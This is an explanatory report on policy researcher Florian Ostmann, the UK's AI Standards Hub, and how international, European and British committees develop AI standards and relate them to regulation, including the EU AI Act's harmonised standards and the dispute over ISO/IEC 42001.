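# Florian Ostmann on International AI Standards and Cooperation Between Countries

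## Who is Florian Ostmann, and what does the AI Standards Hub do internationally?

Florian Ostmann is a policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work concerns technical standards, which are documents that set out requirements, methods or good practice agreed by consensus within a recognised body. He led work on the AI Standards Hub at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Turing founded the Hub with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to inform people about AI standards and help more people take part in developing them. He is now a Distinguished Policy Fellow at the London School of Economics (LSE).

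Ostmann came to standards from philosophy and public policy. He has a doctorate in political philosophy from University College London, according to *Florian Ostmann*, his International Association of Privacy Professionals profile, and a master's degree in public policy from Harvard. At Harvard's Shorenstein Center he studied fairness and transparency in decisions made by algorithms. By 2019 he was a policy fellow at the Turing, according to the World Justice Project's *Florian Ostmann*. His industry-specific work has mostly been on finance. LSE's *Dr Florian Ostmann* mentions a study of responsible AI for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, and another on using data to find modern slavery risks in investments.

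In December 2023 Ostmann was the Turing's head of AI governance and regulatory innovation, according to *Florian Ostmann* (2023), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). By 2024 he was director, according to the UN Global Compact's *Dr. Florian Ostmann*. LSE (2026) announced his appointment on 25 March 2026 and said he was joining from the Turing, but gave no starting date.

Ostmann was still at the Turing, leading its work on the AI Standards Hub, when he spoke at the Hub's first global summit in March 2025. The Hub's page for the summit gives his LSE title and lists the Turing as his previous employer, but the Hub must have updated that entry later, because LSE announced his appointment a year after the summit.

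He also advises international organisations. He belongs to the Network of Experts on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and OECD's *Florian Ostmann* lists him in its expert group on AI incidents. He sits on a World Economic Forum working group on AI regulation. His LSE profile lists no seat on the committees that draft and vote on AI standards. The closest role it lists is past work for an ethics initiative of the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes its own standards. At LSE, he helps run a yearly Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences. LSE's *Latest news from the Data Science Institute* announced the forum's first speakers in late summer 2026.

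### How countries agree on a technical standard

Following a technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. It requires the organisation to write an AI policy, assess its risks and audit itself. Jones and Tan (2023), two BSI managers, described it in their presentation *Formal AI Standardization* as the first such standard an organisation could be certified against.

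ISO and IEC are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish their AI standards jointly. ISO develops a standard in six stages. First, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee vote on a proposal over three months. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must offer active support and nominate experts. A working group then writes the draft. Its members act as independent experts rather than national delegates, even if a national body nominated them. Once the group agrees, the draft goes to the committee, where national bodies comment and vote, if necessary on several versions.

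The fourth stage, the enquiry, opens the draft to a much wider public. All ISO member bodies have three months to circulate it in their countries, and they base their national votes on the comments they collect. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If it also passes a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same rules, ISO publishes the standard.

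The second test can be harder to pass. Jones and Tan counted 37 participating countries in the AI committee in 2023. If only those 37 voted on a draft and none abstained, 25 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but ten votes against would still defeat the draft, since ten is more than a quarter of 37. No single country therefore has a veto, though a group of ten might. The formal definition of consensus, which Jones and Tan quote, also doesn't require unanimity, only general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest.

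The proposal, enquiry and final votes take eight months in total, not counting drafting. ISO/IEC 42001 was already in the work programme when the UK government's *National AI Strategy* appeared in September 2021, and was published more than two years later. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, standards bodies generally review a standard at least every five years, but AI standards are likely to need revision more often.

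### SC 42, JTC 21 and ART/1

Committees at three levels work on AI standards. The international one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and the IEC set up in 2017 as a subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Countries vote through their national standards bodies. Other organisations, including the OECD, the European Commission and Consumers International, have formal liaison status, so they can contribute but not vote.

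The European committee is JTC 21, which belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) presented the new committee as a way to support SC 42's work. According to the scope statement in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a standards catalogue, JTC 21 considers international standards for adoption but also writes its own to support EU legislation and values, including the harmonised standards that the European Commission has requested for the EU AI Act. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, its chair, Hallensleben (2025), reports that about 200 experts from some 25 countries work in the committee directly and more than 1,000 take part at national level. The national standards bodies make the decisions here too. The UK kept its place after leaving the EU because CEN and CENELEC accept members from outside the Union.

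The UK's national committee on AI is BSI's ART/1. It is a "mirror committee", meaning it follows the work of SC 42 and JTC 21 item by item and prepares the British contribution to both. It had 118 experts in 2023. In June 2026, BSI's *ART/1* listed 110 items in progress and 45 published.

Suppose an engineer at a British medical software firm thinks that a draft international standard defines bias in a way that no hospital could apply. The engineer can send BSI a comment during the public enquiry, or apply to join ART/1 by submitting a questionnaire and a CV. ART/1 considers the comment along with everyone else's, and BSI sends the UK's comments and vote to SC 42, which weighs the comment against those from dozens of other countries. BSI can also nominate the engineer to the SC 42 working group that writes the text. This route is more direct, but the engineer then speaks as an independent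 expert, not for the UK. For a European draft, the comment goes through ART/1 to JTC 21 instead.

Finished standards move in the opposite direction, as their names show. SC 42's ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024, on data quality for machine learning, first became a British standard as BS ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024. BSI withdrew that edition in June 2025, and the AI Standards Hub's database now lists BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025, where "EN" marks a European standard. The same text is therefore used at the international, European and national levels, which is what people who want coordination hope for.

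### What the Hub does

The Hub grew out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan. One of its aims was to increase the UK's contribution to global AI standards, to "ensure global interoperability" and keep down the cost of complying with regulation. On 12 January 2022 the government chose the Turing to lead a pilot, with support from BSI and NPL. In the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Chris Philp said, "We want the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards."

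The partners first asked possible users what they needed. According to the AI Standards Hub, they held six roundtables and surveyed more than 300 people, and found that most thought standards were important but had very little experience with them. The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with about £1.3 million in seed funding from the government. According to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, a government-commissioned review of the pilot by Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), the Turing coordinated the partnership and contributed research on AI and society, BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are developed, and NPL, the national measurement institute, contributed expertise in measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. The Hub's website now also lists the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify, as one of the organisations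 behind it.

The AI Standards Hub groups its activities under four "pillars":

- The observatory is a set of searchable databases. The main one tracks standards that various bodies have published or are developing, and others cover laws, policies and strategies from around the world.
- Community and collaboration means workshops, events and online forums, where people from companies, government, universities and civil society can compare priorities.
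- Knowledge and training includes online courses on how standards committees work and how to use the standards they publish.
- Research and analysis covers surveys of the field, studies of gaps in existing standards and policy recommendations.

This work does not include writing standards. *Introducing the Hub's work programme on Trustworthy AI* describes the Hub's first programme, which planned to bring people together to examine the standards then in development on topics such as explainability and discuss where they agreed, where they diverged and what they left out. Such discussions can produce a good comment on a draft, but the comment still has to go through ART/1. BSI represents the UK in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and casts the vote. The Hub has influence only by persuading or equipping people who take part in the committees. It can reach them fairly directly because BSI is one of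 its founders and the database sends visitors to BSI's site, where they can read drafts and comment.

### British influence and global coordination

The Hub says it will work with initiatives around the world to "promote coordination and coherence at the international level". The government, which funded the Hub, also had national aims for it. *The UK's National AI Strategy*, which sets out the government's position on the Hub's website, says the Hub should raise the UK's contribution to global standards and work with "like-minded partners", so that standards reflect "shared values". It warns that if the UK does not take a larger part, the world may adopt standards that conflict with British values. Taylor and colleagues write that the Hub seeks both to advance trustworthy and responsible AI through standards and to increase the UK's influence on those standards.

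These aims are often compatible. A British expert who fixes a muddled definition in SC 42 adds to the UK's standing and also improves a text that every country can use. The aims conflict when the UK prefers one text and most other countries prefer another, or when the countries whose agreement matters most are not like-minded. SC 42 does not select its members by their values, and any participating country may vote. With the 2023 membership, a proposal needed support from 19 countries to get started, and a finished draft needed about 25. A small group of allies could not pass a standard alone, though it could perhaps block one. Anyone who wants a standard to be international has to win over countries outside that group, and may have to give up some of what the group wanted.

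Government policy has moved some way towards recognising this. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's first strategy for digital standards, still describes a coalition of like-minded partners that will "push back collectively against common challenges", but it proposes extending that coalition to "middle ground and developing countries". It also acknowledges that countries the UK disagrees with have useful expertise, and suggests encouraging them to participate while protecting British interests. The strategy names the Hub in only one of its actions, as a way to help people overcome barriers to joining standards bodies. This task is narrower than international coordination, which depends on it. In 2026 the government closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had sponsored the Hub, and divided its responsibilities among three other departments.

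## What does Ostmann say about fragmentation, interoperability and the role of standards?

Ostmann has publicly made two main claims about AI standards. One is that they help organisations comply with regulation and can do some things that regulation can't. The other is that they will succeed only if countries cooperate and many kinds of people help write them.

Supporters of international standards often also point to fragmentation, where countries or bodies set different or conflicting rules and standards for the same AI systems. They hope shared standards will bring "regulatory interoperability", so that a company can use evidence of compliance from one country in another. Ostmann has organised and joined discussions of this argument, but other speakers have set out most of it.

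### The 2023 workshop

In October 2023 Ostmann chaired a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), he opened by saying that the session would consider how wide participation and international cooperation could help "make AI standards a success". He limited the discussion to standards from formally recognised bodies.

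Ostmann wanted wide participation because he thought it would improve the standards. He said that standards committees, unlike regulators' rule-making, are open in principle to everyone with an interest, but that in practice civil society has a weaker voice than industry, and small companies a weaker voice than large ones. He said standards would be "effective and fit for purpose" only if they took in all these perspectives. The Hub's early consultations had identified four obstacles to participation: people couldn't easily find information about standards, lacked the skills to contribute, struggled to convince their employers that the work was worth the time, and needed guidance on which areas mattered most. By then the Hub's database held more than 300 relevant standards.

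When discussing the law, Ostmann mainly described the British government's thinking. Its white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply. Ostmann said standards could provide the detail needed to make these principles meaningful in a particular context. For example, a standard can describe how a bank might test a lending model for fairness. He added that standards could support regulation or "fill regulatory gaps where regulation doesn't exist".

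He said less about why countries should cooperate. He invited people to join up their initiatives and asked the panel for its international priorities, but he never used the words "fragmentation" or "interoperability". The written proposal for the workshop, in the Internet Governance Forum's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), presented broad cooperation and participation as the only route to wide adoption and to "technical and regulatory interoperability". Ostmann was one of four organisers from the Turing, so the proposal is evidence of the team's position and not of his own.

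The panellists were more explicit. Wan Sie Lee, of the Singapore government, said it was important to have "no fragmentation of AI standards and AI regulations". Her agency had worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a "crosswalk", a detailed comparison of Singapore's AI guidelines with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. She said the crosswalk helped international companies check that their practices fitted both. Ashley Casovan, who co-chaired a Canadian initiative on AI standards, wanted an international map of existing work so that countries could avoid duplication and see where they needed to harmonise.

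Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's national AI standards committee, was more relaxed about differences between countries. She thought it was good to see a variety of practices and regulatory initiatives, and that standards could connect them. "It's not about unification, it's about harmonization," she said.

### What he said in 2025 and 2026

At the Hub's March 2025 summit in London, Ostmann gave a talk on the Hub's international work and joined a panel on standards as tools for regulatory interoperability. The AI Standards Hub lists the other speakers as Tatjana Evas of the EU AI Office, Karine Perset of the OECD, Jungwook Kim of the Korea Development Institute and David Leslie of the Turing. The programme describes the topic but not anyone's conclusions. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a Philippine official who attended, writes in a photo caption in *Driving Global AI Cooperation* (2025) that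 Ostmann stressed the importance of global conversations on AI standards. That paraphrase is too general to show where he stood on interoperability.

In July 2025, Ostmann gave the closing remarks at a United Nations event on human rights in AI standards. According to an automatically generated summary in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025), he urged people to think strategically about which standards would be adopted by organisations. If that is accurate, he was also raising a practical problem for interoperability, because a standard that few companies follow can do little to connect two legal systems.

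His clearest statement on regulation came at the March 2026 summit in Glasgow. White (2026) quotes him in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* as saying that standards have an important role in "facilitating the implementation and compliance with regulation". He also called them a complementary tool, capable of "performing functions that regulation can't perform". White, a reporter for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, doesn't name the session. It was probably the panel on the limits of AI regulation, the only one for which the AI Standards Hub (2026) lists him as a speaker.

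This goes further than his 2023 remark about gaps. Legislators can fill a gap by passing a law, but no number of laws would cover a function that regulation "can't perform". White's article includes no example from Ostmann of such a function. One possible example is international reach, since companies anywhere can follow an international standard, while no parliament can make rules for every country.

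Luis Aranda, an OECD economist on the same panel, said that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not "how to measure good". Regulators who want comparable evidence about AI systems therefore also need agreed ways of measuring them.

### How standards could connect different laws

The argument for interoperability starts from the fact that countries regulate AI differently and will probably continue to. *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025), the keynote before Ostmann's panel, compared AI with taxation and education, where countries also follow their own histories and priorities. Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, said the OECD wanted legal frameworks compatible enough for AI systems to operate across borders, rather than full harmonisation of AI regulation.

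Sheehan expected a lack of coordination to lead to high compliance costs, barriers to cross-border deployment and less innovation. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who heads the OECD's AI division, gave the same three warnings in nearly the same words in Glasgow a year later. Their warnings are best read as one institution's position rather than two independent findings. Sheehan did not estimate the costs, and White reports no estimate from Rendtorff-Smith.

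The next step is for shared standards to supply common terms and methods. Two laws may both require companies to report AI incidents, but if they define an incident differently, one report can't satisfy both. Sheehan said that standards had to rest on a common understanding of such concepts, or they "risk reinforcing regulatory fragmentation rather than preventing it". If two bodies each wrote a careful standard around their own definition, companies would have two standards to follow. The month before his speech, the OECD had published a common framework for reporting AI incidents.

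When countries share terms and methods, companies can reuse evidence. Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants in two countries, and both countries accept the same standard for testing it. The software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 84% of the men's. The company sends the same test report to both regulators. One accepts any figure above 80%, while the other demands a justification for the gap. The company needs to run only one test, although the regulators may reach different verdicts because their laws differ.

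This works only if both regulators agree to accept the report, which a voluntary standard can't compel them to do. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. However, Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) that the rules allow exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy goal, and that countries diverge in practice. Singapore's crosswalk with NIST shows a company where the two frameworks overlap, but Lee didn't say that either government would accept evidence prepared for the other.

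Ostmann has stated only part of this argument, that standards add detail to general principles and help organisations comply with regulation. Sheehan and Rendtorff-Smith warned about fragmentation, and Lee came closest to describing how companies could use the same work in more than one country. Khullar makes a related claim in a post on the Hub's blog, *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, writing that standards foster cooperation by establishing common frameworks. Khullar was a research assistant at the Turing, and the post isn't a statement by Ostmann.

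### How much alignment is there already?

In 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts to respond to a statement. It said that international alignment on codes of conduct and standards was sufficient for global companies to put responsible AI requirements into effect across their organisations. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, 72% disagreed:

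| Response | Share of panel |
|---|---|
| Disagreed | 63.9% |
| Disagreed strongly | 8.3% |
| Took neither side | 16.7% |
| Agreed | 2.8% |
| Agreed strongly | 8.3% |

These shares are consistent with 26 of 36 panellists disagreeing. The organisers chose the panellists, so the result doesn't measure opinion among companies or experts in general. Ostmann's panellist profile at MIT Sloan Management Review contains only a biography, so there is no basis for counting him on either side.

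A few panellists did see enough alignment. Amit Shah, of Instalily.ai, called waiting for perfect alignment "a cop-out", because global companies already deal with complex regulation in other fields. David Hardoon, of Aboitiz Data Innovations, thought there was enough agreement on the fundamentals. Even some who saw too little alignment thought companies could act, for example by following the strictest standards that applied to them.

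The result supports the first step of the interoperability argument, that requirements differ in ways that matter to companies. It doesn't show that more international standards would solve the problem, and several panellists gave reasons to doubt that they would.

### Objections and replies

Some disagreements between countries are about values or power, and better technical documents won't settle them. Nanjira Sambuli, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the MIT Sloan panel that "fierce geopolitical competition" surrounded efforts to align codes of conduct. Roberts and Ziosi heard a similar concern when they interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One interviewee said that standards bodies had traditionally dealt with measurements and had little experience of social questions. Another said that a standard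 based on the American "four-fifths rule" would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination.

One reply is that standards can leave such decisions to governments. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes an event where participants favoured voluntary frameworks as a way to combine interoperability with national control. In the recruitment example, the two countries could share a method of calculating selection rates and set their own thresholds. But choosing which groups to compare and which outcomes to count also involves values, and two countries can share less evidence when a standard leaves more of these choices open.

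Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, told the MIT Sloan panel that standards bodies had no common language and no agreed definitions of terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. Yet countries have made progress on some basic terms. Sheehan said that the OECD's definition of an AI system had informed American law, the EU AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, although reaching agreement had been "anything but simple". ISO and IEC have also published a standard on basic AI concepts, ISO/IEC 22989, which covers bias and fairness. It is still easier to agree on what counts as AI than on what counts as fair, because discrimination laws differ and a definition of fairness can determine whether a product passes a test.

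Chesterman also worried that organisations would "simply pick the standards they like". They have many to choose from, including the guidance and tests that industry groups and government AI safety institutes now publish, which can serve much the same purpose as formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options and said that few organisations adopted international AI standards, though some had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001.

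Governments can narrow the choice of standards by giving particular ones a role in law, as the EU is doing, although European standards may then differ from international ones. The ITU report quotes Paul Gaskell, a British official who wanted standards bodies to coordinate to avoid "duplication and fragmentation". Customers could also insist on certification, but Roberts and Ziosi doubt this will put enough pressure on the makers of general-purpose AI, whose customers are spread across many industries.

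An audience member raised a version of this problem with Ostmann in 2023, complaining that governments almost never recognised standards from technical groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. He replied that the Hub wanted to connect these efforts and "provide the full picture". Such an overview helps companies find the most suitable standard, though it can also help them find the least demanding one.

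### Can standards keep up with advanced AI?

Roberts and Ziosi see a more basic problem, which is that it is unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, while companies update language models frequently. If a model changes soon after certification, the certificate may lose its value. Many methods for reducing bias were also designed for systems that sort people or things into categories, for example by accepting or rejecting job applicants. A language model writes text for many purposes, so there may be no single outcome to check.

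They considered replacing the traditional standards bodies with faster organisations, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to connect, whereas AI companies have less reason to agree on safety standards without outside pressure. Speeding up ISO's procedures could weaken the consensus that gives its standards authority, and the process would still be slower than the alternatives.

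Roberts and Ziosi prefer to divide the work. Traditional bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are already well understood, such as how a company should manage risk. Industry groups and AI safety institutes would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new model. A formal standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and an industry group could supply the test. They say their case study isn't meant to represent every area of AI, but slow procedures and changing models also cause problems well outside fairness.

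Their answer is compatible with Ostmann's claim that standards help with compliance, especially standards for how organisations are run. But much of the technical evidence about the newest models would come from outside the formal standards bodies he focused on in 2023. Regulatory interoperability would then also depend on whether countries accepted the same tests from those newer organisations.

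The interviews also complicate his argument for wider participation. The experts agreed that civil society, small companies and poorer countries had too little influence, and one estimated that a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some said that large technology companies placed experts on several national committees, which gave the companies influence over more than one country's vote. But some said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly would reopen questions that others had nearly settled.

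Training like the Hub's could reduce those delays by teaching people the procedures before they join. But it wouldn't pay for anyone's time, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also wanted small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South.

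## Can international standards serve the EU AI Act?

The case for shared standards is hardest to make for the EU AI Act. In many countries, regulators can choose whether to accept evidence based on an international standard. The EU requires its authorities to give weight to certain standards, but only after the European Commission has decided that they fit the law. By late October 2026, the Commission had approved one standard for the Act, a European one that JTC 21 wrote because the Commission considered the closest international standard unsuitable.

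### From legal requirements to a presumption of conformity

The EU has regulated many products in the same way since 1985. The law states what a product must achieve, and standards supply the technical detail. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The process has five steps:

1. The Act sets requirements. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, among other things.
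2. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards that cover those requirements. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, and its request covers ten areas.
3. JTC 21 drafts the standards. Each draft normally goes through a public enquiry and a formal vote of the national standards bodies.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
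5. Authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is the "presumption of conformity".

The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it. Companies can ignore the standards, but they then have to show in some other way that they comply. Each cited standard has an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which requirements the presumption covers.

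A standard has no such effect until it is cited, even if the Commission requested it. Even after citation, national governments and the European Parliament can object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why JTC 21 couldn't simply adopt SC 42's standards

JTC 21 can build on international standards. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt its whole text, as happened with the data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-1. European and international standards bodies can also develop a standard together. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith contrasts a "home-grown" European draft with ISO/IEC 24970, a joint draft on how AI systems should log events.

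The Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they match the Act. An international standard becomes a European one when JTC 21 adopts it, but it must still pass the Commission's assessment before it gives a presumption of conformity.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. Many existing standards would therefore have difficulty meeting the Act's requirements. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, while ISO's general guidance on risk management defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives.

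The international standards also focused on how an organisation is run. The Act regulates products, so the Joint Research Centre wanted standards that covered an AI system from its first design to its use by customers. It added that documents containing only recommendations couldn't support a presumption of conformity, because they set no requirements to check a system against. Many standards didn't address newer technology such as generative AI.

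The Joint Research Centre still saw a use for some international work. It thought that a planned ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could be "a solid foundation", and that parts of the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security would apply to AI. Its main objections concerned risk management and data. The Centre is part of the Commission, so its brief describes what the Commission wanted from standards and isn't an independent verdict on the quality of SC 42's work. A standard can help a company manage AI and still be a poor way to prove compliance with a law about harm to individuals.

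### A CV-screening tool in Britain and the EU

Suppose a firm in Leeds sells CV-scoring software to customers in Britain and the EU. An outside auditor has certified that the firm meets ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

In Britain the certificate can reassure customers and help the firm explain its practices to regulators. No British law gives it a presumption of conformity, and the firm still has to follow discrimination and data protection law. The certificate covers the firm's management system, so it doesn't show that the software treats applicants fairly.

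In the EU the software is high-risk because employers use it for hiring, and the firm's location doesn't exempt it. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of such systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for making sure that their products comply. The European Commission has ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, although the standard looks like a natural way to meet that requirement. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had assessed the standard and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

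The difference could affect how the Leeds firm handles a fault that wrongly rejects a small number of applicants with career gaps. The firm might give the fault a low priority because few customers would notice and the firm would lose little money. Under the Act, it would have to consider the harm to those applicants. Organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are also meant to consider effects on individuals, so a conscientious firm might catch the problem anyway. The Commission objected that the standard as a whole had a different aim.

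JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, lists an annex on how the standard corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, so the firm could probably keep its existing internal audits and much of its record-keeping, and add what Article 17 specifically requires, such as a system for monitoring the software after sale.

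If the firm follows EN 18286, EU authorities must presume that it meets the quality management requirements the standard covers. The firm still has to produce its own evidence that its training data represent the applicants well and that its scores are accurate enough, until the Commission cites standards for those requirements.

The firm can also use EN 18286 at home, because BSI has published the same text as a British standard. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced it on 23 July and described it as "providing presumption of conformity", although the presumption began only when the standard was cited in October. For this firm, a European standard can do more to connect the two markets than the international one. A competitor in Singapore could also buy and follow EN 18286, but Singapore, unlike the UK, has no vote in CEN or CENELEC.

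### The delays and the new dates

The Act's standards have taken much longer than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates for EN 18286.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
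| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect after its citation in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
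| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

The last two dates are new. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment gave the firm in Leeds 16 more months. The standards are voluntary, but according to the European Parliament, the regulation cites their delay as one reason for the postponement.

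The first citation came about three years and five months after the Commission's first request and covers one of the ten areas. In October 2026 JTC 21 was still developing the other standards, with less than 14 months until the first high-risk rules applied. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

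Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been much quicker, since ISO and IEC published it in 2023. That speed is the strongest practical argument for making more use of international standards. But the argument holds only if the Commission was wrong about the standard's aims, or if an imperfect standard would have been better than none for nearly three years. An early presumption of conformity would have given a company certainty, but it might have left the people its system assessed with weaker protection.

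### The dispute over working methods

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes how the delays affected the committee in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a post on the Hub's website written before the EU changed the dates. He reports "heated debates" among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Some wanted to move fast enough to meet the original August 2026 deadline, while others worried about technical quality and consensus. Smith treats both concerns as genuine and doesn't say which side was right.

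JTC 21's size made the problem harder. Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards community has seen. The Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that members often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

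The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme, adopted two decisions that autumn to support JTC 21's work on harmonised standards. Rushing a standard can weaken the consensus behind it, but a standard that arrives after the law takes effect is of little use to companies preparing for it.

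Smith also complains of confusion about how many standards the Act needs, and some sources wrongly say as many as 40. He built a public website to track the standards because getting a clear picture had previously required "insider access to committee meetings" or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes.

### Civil society and access to the committee

Campaigners object to that lack of access. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients.

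The European Commission disagreed that industry dominates JTC 21. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. That doesn't settle the question, because the Commission gave no separate figure for civil society, and an expert who counts as independent may still have corporate clients. Outsiders can't check the membership either, since the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't measure who has time to draft text and attend every meeting.

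Civil society has some influence. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. EU grants to these three organisations and an environmental coalition total about €4.2 million a year, but that has to cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still face long procedures, high costs and a shortage of people with the right skills.

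The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a reasonable objection to banning industry experts but a weaker objection to publishing who employs them. The Commission's main argument against publication was that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

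The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

### How much influence does the Commission have?

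The Commission told the Ombudsman that it isn't "empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They attend meetings, explain the Act and point out problems that might prevent a citation.

In practice, the Commission has a good deal of influence because it decides what to request, comments on drafts and judges the result, and companies have much less reason to use a standard that fails its assessment. For example, the Commission's ruling on ISO/IEC 42001 stopped that international standard from serving as the route to compliance with Article 17, and it didn't need a vote in SC 42 or JTC 21 to do this.

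In the 2016 James Elliott Construction case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that it must therefore monitor them in detail. This makes it harder to adopt international standards unchanged. Countries in SC 42 that have no AI Act have little reason to write standards around the Act's definitions, but the Commission can't cite a standard that departs too far from them. The procedure may also change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation.

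### Ostmann's and the Hub's dealings with the committees

Ostmann's documented involvement in this system has been as a speaker and organiser. He gave a talk on AI in financial services at an ISO/IEC workshop on AI. At the Hub's 2025 summit, he was on a panel with Tatjana Evas of the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act and supplies most of the Commission's observers in JTC 21. There is no evidence that he drafted standards for either committee.

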